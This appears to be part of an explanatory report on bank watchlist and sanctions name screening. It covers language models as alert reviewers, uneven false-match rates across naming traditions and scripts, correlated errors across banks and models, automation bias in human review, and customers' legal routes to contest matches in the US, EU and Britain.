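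Huyut's rates imply that if a model first reviewed the example bank's 19 true alerts and 10,000 false ones, between about 40 and 1,250 innocent customers would reach a second reviewer. The model would wrongly clear an average of 0.3 to 0.4 listed people per bank, or three to four across ten such banks. At £20 a review, the bank would save at least £175,000. Even if the authorities found every wrong clearance and imposed a penalty like Bank of Scotland's each time, the expected cost would be less than £70,000. The bank would therefore save money by using the model, even though more sanctioned people would keep their accounts.

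The bank could instead use the savings to search more widely. Lowering the threshold from 85 to 80 makes the software flag all 20 listed customers, along with 40,000 innocent ones. With a model as first reviewer, a person would review between about 170 and 5,000 of those innocent customers, compared with 10,000 at the old threshold without a model. The expected number of listed customers who get through would fall from one to about 0.4. Both errors would become less frequent, but only because the bank also lowered its threshold.

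One objection to this calculation is that listed people found only at the lower threshold have names less like their entries, so they are more likely to be cleared by mistake. Huyut's results suggest that the models handle this fairly well. Adding embeddings found 22 more listed customers, and the models passed on 20 to 22 more. The date rule passed on only two more, because it also required a high letter-based score. The models' gain roughly offset the listed people they wrongly cleared elsewhere, so on the corrected data they passed on about as many listed people as the rule did, and far fewer innocent customers.

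A model's mistakes may also be harder to catch than a person's. Two tired reviewers make different mistakes, so a second review of the same file has a fair chance of finding the error. A model with fixed settings tends to give the same answer again. If several banks use the same model and it clears a listed person at one of them, it is likely to clear that person at the others.

Researchers don't yet know whether language models let more listed people through than human reviewers do. Huyut compared the models with a rule, and He and colleagues assumed the experts were always right. Human reviewers also clear true alerts, as one did at Bank of Scotland. The models in Huyut's test would already be an improvement if first reviewers wrongly clear more than about 2% of true alerts, but no published study has measured that rate.

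## Which groups are flagged by mistake

The false alert rate describes a bank's customers as a whole, but the risk of a false match varies with the customer's name. For a single unlisted customer, the expected number of false matches is roughly

expected false matches = E × q

where E is the number of list entries whose names come from the same naming tradition as the customer's, such as Arabic or German, and q is the chance that one of those names resembles the customer's closely enough to raise an alert. Names from other traditions rarely score high enough to matter. Communities differ in E and q, and in how easily a reviewer can clear the alert.

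### Why some names trigger more alerts

Sanctions follow wars and foreign policy, so list entries cluster in a few regions. Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi are the most common languages of origin on OFAC's lists, according to Allen and Hatfield. Suppose a list has 4,000 Arabic names and 200 German ones, and a customer's name has a one-in-a-million chance of falsely matching any one list name in the same language. The chance of a false match is then 0.4% for a customer with an Arabic name and 0.02% for one with a German name. If a bank has 50,000 customers with Arabic names and 950,000 with German names, it will get about 200 false matches on the Arabic names and 190 on the German ones. Customers with Arabic names are 5% of the total but account for more than half of the false matches.

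Shahbazi, Danevski and colleagues (2023), in *Through the Fairness Lens*, simulated a no-fly list using a public set of American criminal records. Black people made up 20% of the simulated passengers and 52% of the list, and the researchers altered letters in the listed names. They then compared the records using five matching programs based on neural networks. Depending on the program, 17% to 31% of the matches declared for Black passengers were false, compared with 5% to 22% for white passengers. One program matched a James Brown with a "Samanthai Browne". The older statistical programs they tested made no errors on these records, so the unbalanced list did harm only when a program was prone to mistakes.

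Shared surnames raise q. If a community has 10,000 equally common surnames, two unrelated members have a 1 in 10,000 chance of sharing one. With only 100 surnames, the chance is 1 in 100. Some real surnames are more common than others, which makes sharing even more likely. If names in the Arabic group were five times as likely to coincide as German ones, the chance of a false match in the example would rise from 0.4% to 2%.

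An Arabic name can often be transliterated in several ways. If a vendor stores ten spellings of one name, the software has ten chances to match each customer, and some of those spellings will be other people's real names. If the vendor stores only one, the software is more likely to miss the listed person. This problem is much less common with German names, which usually have one spelling in Latin letters.

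If a watchlist entry has no birth date, a reviewer has little evidence after an alert to clear a namesake such as Samira Haddad, the pharmacist in Antwerp. OpenSanctions found gaps in data on politicians from smaller countries, which suggests that this problem affects some nationalities more than others. Huyut left out entries without a birth date, so that test can't show which communities are most affected.

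### When one community suffers both errors

Software can flag more of a community's members by mistake without catching more of those who are listed. Suppose a watchlist includes a man called Li Wei, and a bank screens its customers using edit similarity with a threshold of 85. If the bank's record of the listed man has one wrong letter, the names differ in one of six characters and score 83, so he triggers no alert. Every other customer called Li Wei scores 100 and triggers one. If the listed man were called Wolfgang Schneider, one wrong letter would give a score of 94, because his name is three times as long, and the software would catch him. Lowering the threshold to 80 would catch Li Wei too, but it would also flag everyone called Li Mei.

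Shahbazi and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second test, using the names of computer science professors in China and Germany. They changed letters in one copy of each name and had the programs match the copies. The neural programs gave these results:

| Program | Detection rate, China | Detection rate, Germany | False share of matches, China | False share of matches, Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
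| DeepMatcher | 48% | 72% | 21% | 13% |
| Ditto | 59% | 85% | 23% | 6% |
| GNEM | 78% | 90% | 17% | 8% |
| HierMatcher | 47% | 78% | 22% | 11% |
| MCAN | 40% | 70% | 14% | 6% |

All five programs missed more of the true matches for professors in China, and a larger share of the matches they declared for these professors was false. Shahbazi and colleagues attribute both problems to the similarity of Chinese names written in Latin letters. One program matched Qingming Huang with Qing-Hu Huang, a different person, but failed to match Linlin Shen with a copy of that name with one letter changed.

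The false shares exaggerate the difference because the researchers had discarded 80% of the non-matching pairs that included a professor in Germany, which removed most of the opportunities for false matches there. This does not affect the detection rates, which depend only on true pairs. Whether China does worse on both measures also depends on the method. Four older programs, including a decision tree and a random forest, found more of the true matches for China (95% to 96%) than for Germany (87% to 90%), but their false share was still higher for China (2% to 11%, compared with 0% to 2%).

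### Matches lost in the first search

The quick search that picks out candidates can also treat groups differently. *Evaluating Blocking Biases in Entity Matching* measured pair completeness, the share of true pairs that survive the search, separately for a minority and a majority group in each of seven data sets. With one search method, the gap was 18 points, and it stayed the same after the researchers passed the candidates to a hypothetical matcher that made no mistakes. Another method had a gap of one point on the same data.

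Improving a search overall did not reliably make it more equal. On a set of music records, the method that kept the most true pairs (98%) still had a gap of 7.5 points between the groups. These results are limited evidence about people, since the "minority" in the 18-point case was Microsoft products in a shopping catalogue, and some gaps in other data sets favoured the minority.

Huyut's results for personal names show how unequal the search can be. Each row of the table covers 200 invented customers and gives the share of listed people for whom the software raised an alert on the right entry.

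| Customer's name compared with the list entry | Letter-based search | With embeddings added |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 100% | 100% |
| Listed alias | 100% | 100% |
| Different word order or a missing part | 100% | 100% |
| One or two typing errors | 99% | 99.5% |
| Cyrillic name in its Turkish spelling | 90.5% | 96% |
| Arabic-origin name in its Turkish spelling | 69% | 74% |

The search handles typing errors almost perfectly, but it misses 31% of the listed people whose Arabic-origin names have a Turkish spelling. Embeddings helped more with Cyrillic names, whose list entries often include the original script. Of the 7,103 entries in the test, 5,090 had a name in a non-Latin script, so a bank that loads only the Latin names loses information that could help it find these people. Huyut generated the Turkish spellings by rule, so the rates for real customers may differ.

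### The same person in another script

Language models can compare names across scripts, but their judgments may depend on the script. Gopal, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Same Entity, Different Script*, collected 601 pairs of names from Wikidata. Each pair joined a person's usual name with an alias, birth name, pseudonym or nickname, and both names existed in Latin letters and in Devanagari, the script of Marathi and Hindi. The researchers asked a model whether the two names belonged to one person. For comparison, they also paired each person with somebody else, usually of the same occupation, such as Lady Gaga with Reese Witherspoon.

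When the question was in Marathi, the small model Qwen2.5-7B recognised 35.1% of the true pairs in Latin letters and 8.5% in Devanagari. It correctly rejected more than 98% of the false pairs in both scripts. When the question was in English, it recognised 56.3% of the true pairs in Latin letters and 28.2% in Devanagari. In a second test with 374 pairs, it recognised 5.3% of the true pairs in Malayalam, a script from southern India, and 48.8% of the same pairs in Latin letters.

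Gemma-2-2b accepted 92% of the true pairs in Devanagari, but also 75% of the false ones. Mistral Small, a larger model, recognised 40% of the true pairs in Latin letters and 14% in Devanagari. Sarvam-M, a model of the same size adapted to Indian languages, recognised 82% in Latin letters and 75% in Devanagari, but accepted about a third of the false pairs in Devanagari.

Much of Qwen's failure came from its threshold for answering yes. Its internal scores usually ranked true pairs above false ones even when it answered no to both. Gopal and colleagues added one constant to all the Marathi scores, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold. On 120 held-out pairs, this raised the share of true pairs recognised in Devanagari from 6% to 81% and the share of false pairs accepted from 1% to 5%. A 5% error rate per pair would be far too high for comparing each customer with a whole list,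 but a model that reviews alerts checks only a few pairs per customer. A bank that sets one threshold for all scripts would miss this improvement.

Converting the names to Latin letters with software did not reliably help. Five automatic schemes reproduced the person's usual Latin spelling for only 0.8% to 4.5% of the names, whereas supplying that spelling restored the better results. For a watchlist, the spelling on a person's passport is therefore more useful than one that software derives from the original script.

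The test is harder than ordinary screening because no spelling rule connects a pseudonym to a birth name, and the models are small by current standards. The gap may therefore be a different size in a bank's system. But the test does isolate the effect of the script, because the people and the question stay the same.

### What a name suggests to a model

A model can also draw conclusions from a name that have nothing to do with identity. In *MortarBench*, Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models as assistants to American mortgage officers. To look for bias, they inserted deposits into a bank statement, each labelled with "ACH CREDIT" (a common type of American bank transfer) and the sender's name, and asked the models which deposits could be of foreign origin. Only the name varied, as in the paired-name tests that auditors use.

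The models marked a deposit as possibly foreign in 15.7% of cases when the sender had an English name and in 74.0% when the name was Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi or Chinese. Much of this gap came from the script. The models marked 92.4% of deposits when Arabic, Hindi and Chinese names were written in their own scripts, but 52.9% when the same names were written in Latin letters, close to the 46.4% for Spanish and French names.

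Toles and colleagues then changed the procedure. The model had to list every deposit that might qualify, state its assumptions and rate its confidence from 1 to 5, and a program discarded everything rated below 5. The gap between English and other names changed as follows:

| Model | Gap before, in points | Gap after, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 42 | 0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42 | 18 |
| Qwen3 32B | 56 | 22 |
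| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66 | 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58 | 58 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70 | 60 |

Claude's figure stayed the same because two changes cancelled out. Before, Claude marked 40% of the English names and nearly all the others. Afterwards, it marked no English, Spanish or French names, but still marked 90% to 100% of those in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script. When Toles and colleagues wrote those names in Latin letters, it marked none.

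The test used only ten names per language, so one name changes a model's rate for that language by ten percentage points. Models were asked which deposits "could be" foreign, which encourages them to include doubtful cases. They were also reviewing mortgages and did not have to decide whether a person was on a watchlist. The results are still relevant to screening because a model that reviews alerts also reads the customer's name, and could infer a foreign connection from a foreign-looking name when nothing else in the file supports one.

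*Obscured but Not Erased* (Pelosio, Batra and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the British bank NatWest, tested language models on questions designed to reveal stereotypes about nationalities, such as which of two people was arrested when the text does not say. The right answer is "unknown". When the researchers replaced the nationalities with first names typical of them, GPT-4o still made 68% as many errors as before, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini 76%. Newer models may do better. A similar problem arises when a model searches for adverse media and an article names several people without making clear which of them the police arrested.

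Before a model assesses an article, software must recognise the names in it, and some names are harder to recognise. *Behind the Mask* (2022) tested programs that find personal names in text, and most of them missed Asian and Pacific Islander names more often than others. In one data set, nearly all the names in this group that the programs missed most often were two letters long. Length only partly explains the difference, since the programs missed Asian and Pacific Islander names more often than Hispanic or white names of the same length. The programs also had difficulty recognising names that are ordinary words or places, and missed "Egypt" more often than "Georgia". An adverse media search that relies on such a program will overlook more of the reports about people with these names.

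### Fewer people flagged, more often

When a model clears most false alerts, the remaining ones fall on a narrower group. Suppose a bank has 10,000 false alerts. In 8,000 of them the birth dates conflict, and in the other 2,000 the list entry has no birth date. A model clears 98% of the first group and, under a policy like the one Huyut used, none of the second. The number of false alerts that reach a second reviewer falls from 10,000 to 2,160, but the share with no listed birth date rises from 20% to 93%. The bank can truthfully report that it stops far fewer innocent people, although those whose namesake's entry lacks a birth date are stopped as often as before.

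The same person may then face the same error elsewhere. Suppose three banks each wrongly refuse 5% of innocent applicants and wrongly accept 2% of applicants on the watchlist. The result for someone who applies to all three depends on whether the banks' errors are independent.

| Outcome | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent person refused by at least one bank | 1 in 7 | 1 in 20 |
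| Innocent person refused by all three | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Listed person accepted by at least one bank | 1 in 17 | 1 in 50 |
| Listed person accepted by all three | 1 in 125,000 | 1 in 50 |

Out of a million innocent people who apply to three banks, 125 would have no account if the banks' errors were independent, and 50,000 if they were identical. Identical errors affect fewer people overall, but everyone affected is rejected by all three banks. A listed person may need only one account to move money, and would have three chances to open it if the errors were independent, but only one chance if they were identical.

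Different banks' name-screening errors were never close to independent, even before language models. Samira Haddad's name is the same at every bank, and many banks buy their lists from the same vendors. Human reviewers introduce some variety, which disappears if the banks replace them with one model. Results from MortarBench suggest that a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Toles and colleagues asked each question twice with different documents. When Gemini 3.1 Pro got the first version wrong, it got the second wrong 76% of the time, compared with 7% when it had got the first right.

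### Errors that different models share

Buying models from different companies is of limited help because the models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when different companies had built them. The paper also simulated a job market in which 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the employers' choices had been independent.

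Part of the convergence comes from post-training, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, gave ten models from ten developers pairs of invented job applicants and compared each model before and after this stage. The share of applicants whom all ten models rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. After post-training, this share ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across groups defined by race, gender and age, mainly because the models disfavoured older applicants. Post-training also made the models better at choosing well-qualified applicants.

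Field evidence from hiring shows a smaller effect. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) covers 4 million applications to 156 employers that used the same vendor, pymetrics, between 2018 and 2022. The vendor scored applicants on online games, using 555 models for 1,746 positions. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten, more than independent decisions would produce. The paper also examines an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, where the rejections matched what independent decisions would produce.

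The two data sets cover different jobs and countries, so the vendor may not explain the whole difference. The parallel with banking is also imperfect, but pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, much as every bank screens a customer using the same name and birth date. The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models, and none of the applicants failed all of them. At least in that system, applying more widely would eventually have helped, but Samira Haddad has fewer banks to choose from than an applicant has employers.

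*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) accepts that when every firm applies a fixed threshold, a person has a better chance of getting through somewhere if the firms use different algorithms. This is the situation with bank accounts, because a bank accepts anyone who passes its checks. Shared models may matter less than these figures suggest where the number of places is fixed, as it can be with jobs. The paper points out that the same number of people then go without a job whether or not employers share an algorithm, and sharing changes only who they are.

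Other research suggests that the effect depends on how firms use the data and models they share. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) found that systems trained on the same data reliably concentrated bad outcomes on the same people. Building different systems on one underlying model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it. Two banks that use the same model with different policies, thresholds and lists may therefore disagree more often than two that buy the same finished product. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that a group can make worse decisions overall by sharing one algorithm, even if that algorithm is more accurate for each member on its own. A bank that compares products only by their accuracy on its own customers will not notice this problem.

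Sharing a model has one advantage for the people affected. Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination is easier to find and remove when one algorithm makes all the decisions. If a vendor corrects an error in a shared model, every bank that uses it gets the fix, whereas a customer refused by three different systems has to get three errors corrected.

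## Contesting a match made by a bank or data company

A customer can contest a match only if she knows about it, and firms often don't tell her. Tom and Nanci Kubbany were about to buy their first home, in Arcata, California, when their mortgage broker stopped returning their calls. They later found an alert about the name "Hassan" on the credit report in their loan file, according to *How a Treasury Department Terrorist Watchlist Ensnares Everyday Consumers* (2007). inewsource (2018) reported that lenders have also refused people credit because of an alert without telling them the reason.

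### Why a bank may have to stay silent

Banks must report customers they suspect of money laundering to a government unit, and the law forbids them to tip off the customer, who could then move the money or destroy evidence. Article 73 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) bans a bank from telling a customer that it has assessed her transactions for suspicion, that it has sent or will send a report, or that anyone is carrying out, or may carry out, an analysis of money laundering or terrorist financing. The United States has a similar ban, and in Britain a bank employee who warns a customer can go to prison.

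A match with a sanctions list is not in itself a suspicion, and Article 73 does not mention sanctions checks. If a bank stops the application of Samira Haddad, the pharmacist in Antwerp, because her name resembles that of Samira Hadad, who is on the list, it can probably tell her so, since the list is public. But if the bank cannot finish its checks, it must report any suspicion that arises from that failure. If the list gave no birth date for Hadad and the pharmacist could not prove that she was somebody else, the bank might refuse her and report her. It could then tell her about the refusal but not about the report.

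The regulation also protects a bank that reports someone in good faith, even if no crime took place, so Haddad could not claim damages from the bank for a mistaken report. An existing customer can also face an unexplained delay, because the bank must hold a suspicious payment until it has reported the payment to the authorities. It may then release the money if they give no contrary instruction within three working days.

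A customer cannot tell whether a bank is silent because the law requires it or because explaining is inconvenient. The FCA's review of how firms treat PEPs found that five of 15 firms explained refusals and closures poorly, which suggests that the law is not the only reason for the silence.

### The car buyer on the "terrorist list"

The leading American case began on 27 February 2011, when Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car at a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California. The dealer ran a credit check, and the report from TransUnion, one of the three largest American credit reporting agencies, carried an alert that his name matched a name on OFAC's list. A salesman told him that the dealership would not sell him the car because he was on a "terrorist list", and his wife bought it in her own name.

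According to the Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), TransUnion had sold this alert as an extra service since 2002. Its supplier's software compared only first and last names with the list. The salesman also ignored the birth dates of the two listed men, which were in the report the dealer received and made it clear that neither was Ramirez, according to Wyman in *Ninth Circuit Examines Standing for Class Members*.

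Ramirez asked TransUnion for his file the next day. The company sent him a copy without the alert, along with a summary of his legal rights. In a second letter, it told him that his name was a potential match, but it left out the summary and gave no instructions for disputing the alert. According to Fox Business' *Credit Reports Falsely Tag Consumers as Terrorists, Drug Traffickers*, when he tried to dispute it, TransUnion told him that neither he nor the company could fix the problem. Ramirez consulted a lawyer and cancelled a trip to Mexico. TransUnion eventually removed the alert.

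He sued in 2012 under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the American law on credit reports, for himself and everyone else to whom TransUnion had sent a letter like his second one between 1 January and 26 July 2011, 8,185 people in all. The Act requires credit reporting agencies to follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy", to show consumers everything in their files on request, and to include a summary of their rights. If an agency willfully breaks these rules, a consumer can claim between $100 and $1,000 without proving any loss, and the jury can add punitive damages.

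The jury found that TransUnion had willfully broken all three rules. It awarded each person $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, or about $60 million in total. The federal appeals court in California cut the punitive damages to four times the statutory damages, reducing the total to about $40 million. It considered TransUnion's earlier conduct. In 2010 another appeals court, the Third Circuit, had ruled against the company over the same product in a case brought by Sandra Cortez, who was also flagged while buying a car. According to The National Law Review, the listed person had a different birth date from hers, and TransUnion had refused to act on her dispute.

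### Why 6,332 people could not sue

The Supreme Court reversed the award in June 2021 by five votes to four. It assumed for the sake of argument that TransUnion had broken the accuracy rule for everyone, and considered who had standing, the right to bring a claim in federal court. A plaintiff needs a concrete harm, and the breach of a statute is not enough by itself. If the harm is neither physical nor financial, the Court asks whether it closely resembles a harm for which American courts have traditionally allowed people to sue.

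The closest comparison was defamation, which requires that someone other than the victim receives the damaging statement. TransUnion had sent other businesses reports containing the alert about 1,853 people, including Ramirez, so those people could sue. The company argued that "potential match" was literally true, but the Court found that being labelled a potential terrorist does much the same harm as being labelled a terrorist. The parties had agreed that no potential creditor received a report about the other 6,332 people in those seven months. The Court compared their alerts to a defamatory letter that the writer keeps in a desk drawer. The risk that TransUnion would send the alerts later might have supported an order to stop the practice, but not damages. Only Ramirez could sue over the defective letters, because nobody had shown that the others opened theirs.

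The main objection is that TransUnion's business is selling credit reports, and Justice Kagan asked in dissent why it was so speculative that such a company would sell one. Justice Thomas argued that the Act gives each consumer a right of her own, so violating that right is injury enough. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, reports in its summary *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* that the federal government had also taken the view that the whole class could sue.

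The ruling reasonably identifies who had been harmed by July 2011, but it gives agencies only a weak incentive to match carefully. An agency can now leave false alerts in its files and owe damages in federal court only for those it sends out. The people affected also have to show that it sent them, although the agency holds the records.

Ramirez's lawyers alleged in *Joint Report re: Post-Appeal Proceedings*, a November 2021 court filing, that TransUnion had kept matching on names alone for years after a witness testified that it had added a birth-date filter by 2014. Their examples included Miguel Rodriguez, a class member whose 2018 report still linked him to a listed man whose birth date was 33 years from his own. He disputed the alert that year, and TransUnion did not remove it. The lawyers also noted that a person whose report went to a lender in December 2010 counted as unharmed, because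 the period the parties had agreed on began in January 2011.

The parties settled before the court ruled on these allegations. TransUnion paid $9 million, or more than $2,200 a person after lawyers' fees and other costs, according to the Northern District of California's *Ramirez v. Trans Union, LLC* (2022). The 6,332 could join if they showed that another business had received their alert during the same period. Only 305 filed a claim, and the administrator accepted 147, or 2.3% of the group. Claim rates in class actions are usually low, so this figure does not show how many reports TransUnion sent. Another 420 people who were not on any list of class members tried to claim.

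### When credit-reporting law covers screening

The Fair Credit Reporting Act applies to companies that compile information about people and supply it to others. Banks usually screen by loading OFAC's list into their own software and checking their own customers. On an ordinary reading, the Act does not cover these checks because the bank supplies no information to others, so most bank customers probably have no claim under the best-known American case on false matches.

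A customer is in a better position to contest an alert if it came from a report the bank bought. A lender that turns her down because of the report must tell her so and name the agency that supplied it. She can then dispute the alert with the agency, which normally has 30 days to investigate. OFAC also directs consumers to the credit bureau, saying that only the bureau can remove an alert from the report and that a lender should disregard an alert about somebody else. According to TransUnion's *Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) FAQs*, the company's contracts now forbid clients to refuse anyone because of an alert. A refused customer is not a party to the contract, so this helps her only if TransUnion enforces it.

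In November 2021, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published an opinion that matching on names alone breaks the accuracy rule. It warned that the practice misidentifies Hispanic, Black and Asian people more often because their communities have fewer different surnames, according to Orrick's *CFPB affirms name-only matching practices violate FCRA* (2021). The Bureau withdrew the opinion on 12 May 2025, according to the National Consumer Law Center's entry for the CFPB's *Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures* (2021). The statute has not changed, so a consumer can still make the same argument in court, but without the regulator's support.

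OFAC allows a bank or other firm that blocked property because of mistaken identity to unblock it and file a report afterwards. The customer therefore needs a licence from OFAC only if the bank still believes she is the listed person. OFAC no longer confirms or rules out matches for firms, so the outcome depends on whether the customer can persuade the bank.

### An alert that nobody read

American courts have since further narrowed the right to sue. Marco Fernandez came back from a deployment with the US Navy in 2018 and applied for a flat in Maryland. The landlord's screening company, RentGrow, flagged anyone whose first and last names were each within one or two letters of a listed name. It reported a possible match between Fernandez and Mario Alberto Fernandez Santana, a Mexican seven years older whom OFAC had linked to drug trafficking. The landlord first turned Fernandez down over criminal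 records that belonged to somebody else, but reversed the decision two days later when he explained the mistake.

Fernandez sued RentGrow over the OFAC alert, and the trial court let him represent everyone in the same position. The Fourth Circuit appeals court overturned that decision in *Fernandez v. RentGrow, Inc.* (2024). The property manager had testified that she was not sure what OFAC was, and there was no evidence that she or anyone else at her company had read the alert. A defamatory statement harms a reputation only if a third party reads and understands it, so sending the report was not enough to show harm. The court relied on a remark in the Ramirez ruling that a document must be "actually read and not merely processed".

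If a landlord's or lender's software reads a watchlist alert and no person does, a court that follows the Fourth Circuit may find no damage to the applicant's reputation. An applicant who lost the flat or loan because of the alert could point to that loss instead. Someone who faced only a delay or a second set of questions would have a harder time proving harm, even though a program had treated her as a possible drug trafficker.

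These limits apply only to federal courts. In October 2024 two consumer organisations and a law firm sued RentGrow in the local court of Washington, D.C., under the city's own consumer protection law. They alleged that its automatically generated reports contain serious errors and biases that deprive people of housing, according to EPIC's *NACA v. RentGrow*. Such a suit can challenge the practice as a whole, so the plaintiffs need not prove who read which alert.

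### European rights against the bank itself

In the European Union, Haddad has rights against the bank even if it bought the alert from another company. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles her to a copy of the data the bank holds about her, normally within a month, and to have wrong data corrected. If the bank refuses, she can complain to the national data protection authority or go to court, and she can claim compensation for damage. National laws against money laundering can restrict her access if it would reveal an investigation. The right to correction is also limited here, because her name and birth date are already right and she wants to correct the bank's conclusion that they belong to Hadad.

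Article 22 of the GDPR gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects her in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for consent, for contracts and for decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. For years, companies that produced scores argued that Article 22 did not apply to them because the lender made the decision. Lenders could answer that the decision was not solely automated because a member of staff had approved it.

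The EU's Court of Justice closed much of that gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor SCHUFA score, and the bureau would not explain in detail how it had calculated the score. The Court ruled that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make or end a contract. In February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, it added that the company must give the person an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. A company that claims trade secrets must show the material to the authority or court, which then decides what the person may see.

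Both cases concerned predictions of whether a person would pay, and the Court has not decided whether the same reasoning covers name-matching scores. It seems to apply when a bank follows a vendor's score almost automatically. It does not apply when the bank's reviewers compare birth dates and clear most alerts, since the score then only starts the inquiry.

From 10 July 2027, Article 76(5) of the EU's anti-money-laundering regulation will let banks make automated decisions on certain conditions, as the GDPR's exception for decisions authorised by law permits. The article limits the data that the system may use and requires meaningful human intervention in decisions about customers. Customers may obtain an explanation of a decision and challenge it, except in relation to a report of suspicion.

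Article 76(5) helps Haddad more than anything in the American cases, because she does not have to show that anyone read the alert or prove a loss. But it does not set a deadline, name a body to hear the challenge or define "meaningful". If the bank has also reported her, it has to explain the refusal without revealing the report, and a cautious bank may explain very little. How useful the right is will depend on whether supervisors accept "we could not complete our checks" as an explanation. To let her respond, an explanation would have to include the list entry, the details that matched and the details the bank could not compare.

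She has further arguments under the same article. A bank that uses data on criminal offences must have procedures that distinguish allegations, investigations, proceedings and convictions. A system that turns any accusation in the news into one risk score would have difficulty meeting that condition. Data on criminal offences, and sensitive data such as ethnic origin, must also come from reliable sources and be accurate and up to date. The bank may not use either kind of data to reach discriminatory decisions.

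Under Article 75, banks can share information about higher-risk customers in approved partnerships, so one bank's mistaken suspicion can reach another. The receiving bank must make its own assessment before it acts, and if it refuses the customer, it must record that the information came from a partnership. Banks may share an AI system's output in the partnership only if people have adequately overseen the process that produced it.

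### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, and a bank's watchlist screening system does not appear to be one. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems used to assess people's creditworthiness, with an exception for detecting financial fraud, but it does not include checks against sanctions or PEP lists. Some systems that border authorities use to identify people are on the list, so the same matching software could be high-risk when used at an airport but not at a bank.

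This affects appeals because the Act's own right to an explanation covers only decisions based on listed high-risk systems. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for listed uses from August 2026 until December 2027 at the latest. The delay would make little difference to a bank's name matching, and Haddad would rely on the GDPR and Article 76(5) in any case.

### Closures and the ombudsman in Britain

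Britain has approached the problem through rules on ending contracts. If a customer opened her account on or after 28 April 2026, the provider must give her 90 days' notice before closing it, up from two months, and written reasons specific enough for her to understand the decision. Exceptions include suspected serious crime and cases where other law requires the provider to end the contract. The provider also need not give reasons if doing so would break the law, for example by tipping her off.

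Because of the exceptions, a customer whom the bank mistakes for a sanctioned person may get neither the full notice nor the explanation that it must give a customer it drops for commercial reasons. The rule also covers only account closures, so it would not help someone in Haddad's position whose application the bank refuses. Older accounts keep the shorter notice period.

The Financial Ombudsman Service settles disputes between customers and financial firms free of charge. A customer can go to it once the firm has given its final answer, or after eight weeks without one, and the ombudsman's decision binds the firm if she accepts it. The ombudsman can also accept evidence from the bank in confidence, so the person deciding the complaint can see a file that the customer may not. This partly solves the tipping-off problem, because somebody outside the bank can check whether the alert was sound.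 The customer still has to argue without knowing the case against her, and an ombudsman who rejects her complaint may be unable to tell her why.

### Claims against the database company

Haddad's problem is a false match. When the software has found the right person but the entry is unjustified, a bank may have no reason to reconsider, and the customer has to challenge the entry with the organisation that made it, as Finsbury Park Mosque in London did. HSBC closed the mosque's account in 2014, saying only that it fell outside the bank's "risk appetite". The mosque later learned that World-Check, a commercial database that many banks use, had listed it under terrorism. The entry was based on the mosque's past under an extremist preacher, although new trustees had taken over in 2005.

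The mosque sued Thomson Reuters, which then owned World-Check, for libel. In February 2017 the company apologised in the High Court and paid £10,000 in damages plus legal costs. Because the case was settled, there was no ruling on how careful a database company must be. To contest an entry as the mosque did, a listed customer must first find out which database the bank used, which the bank might not tell her. She must then see the entry and persuade the company or a court that it is wrong.

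The GDPR makes these steps easier in principle. A company that collects data about someone from other sources must normally tell her within a month, unless informing everyone would take disproportionate effort. A company with millions of people in its database can readily claim that exception. It must also pass corrections on to everyone who received the data, with the same exception. The main advantage of complaining to the data company is that one successful complaint can reach every subscribing bank, though it does not oblige them to reopen accounts they have already closed.

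### Do reviewers overrule the software?

European law relies on human reviewers to catch the machine's mistakes. Under guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, a reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, because routinely approving the output does not count as human review. The published experiments on whether reviewers do change decisions come from fields other than watchlist screening.

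Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to point out, while students without an aid noticed 97% of them. Those with the aid also followed its wrong advice about two-thirds of the time, although their instruments contradicted it. In watchlist screening, overlooking an event corresponds to missing a match, and following wrong advice corresponds to a reviewer confirming a false match.

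A wrong AI suggestion can mislead even experienced reviewers. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, both the least and the most experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced did so 20% of the time and the most experienced 45%. Screening reviewers have an easier task in one respect, because they can compare birth dates instead of interpreting an image.

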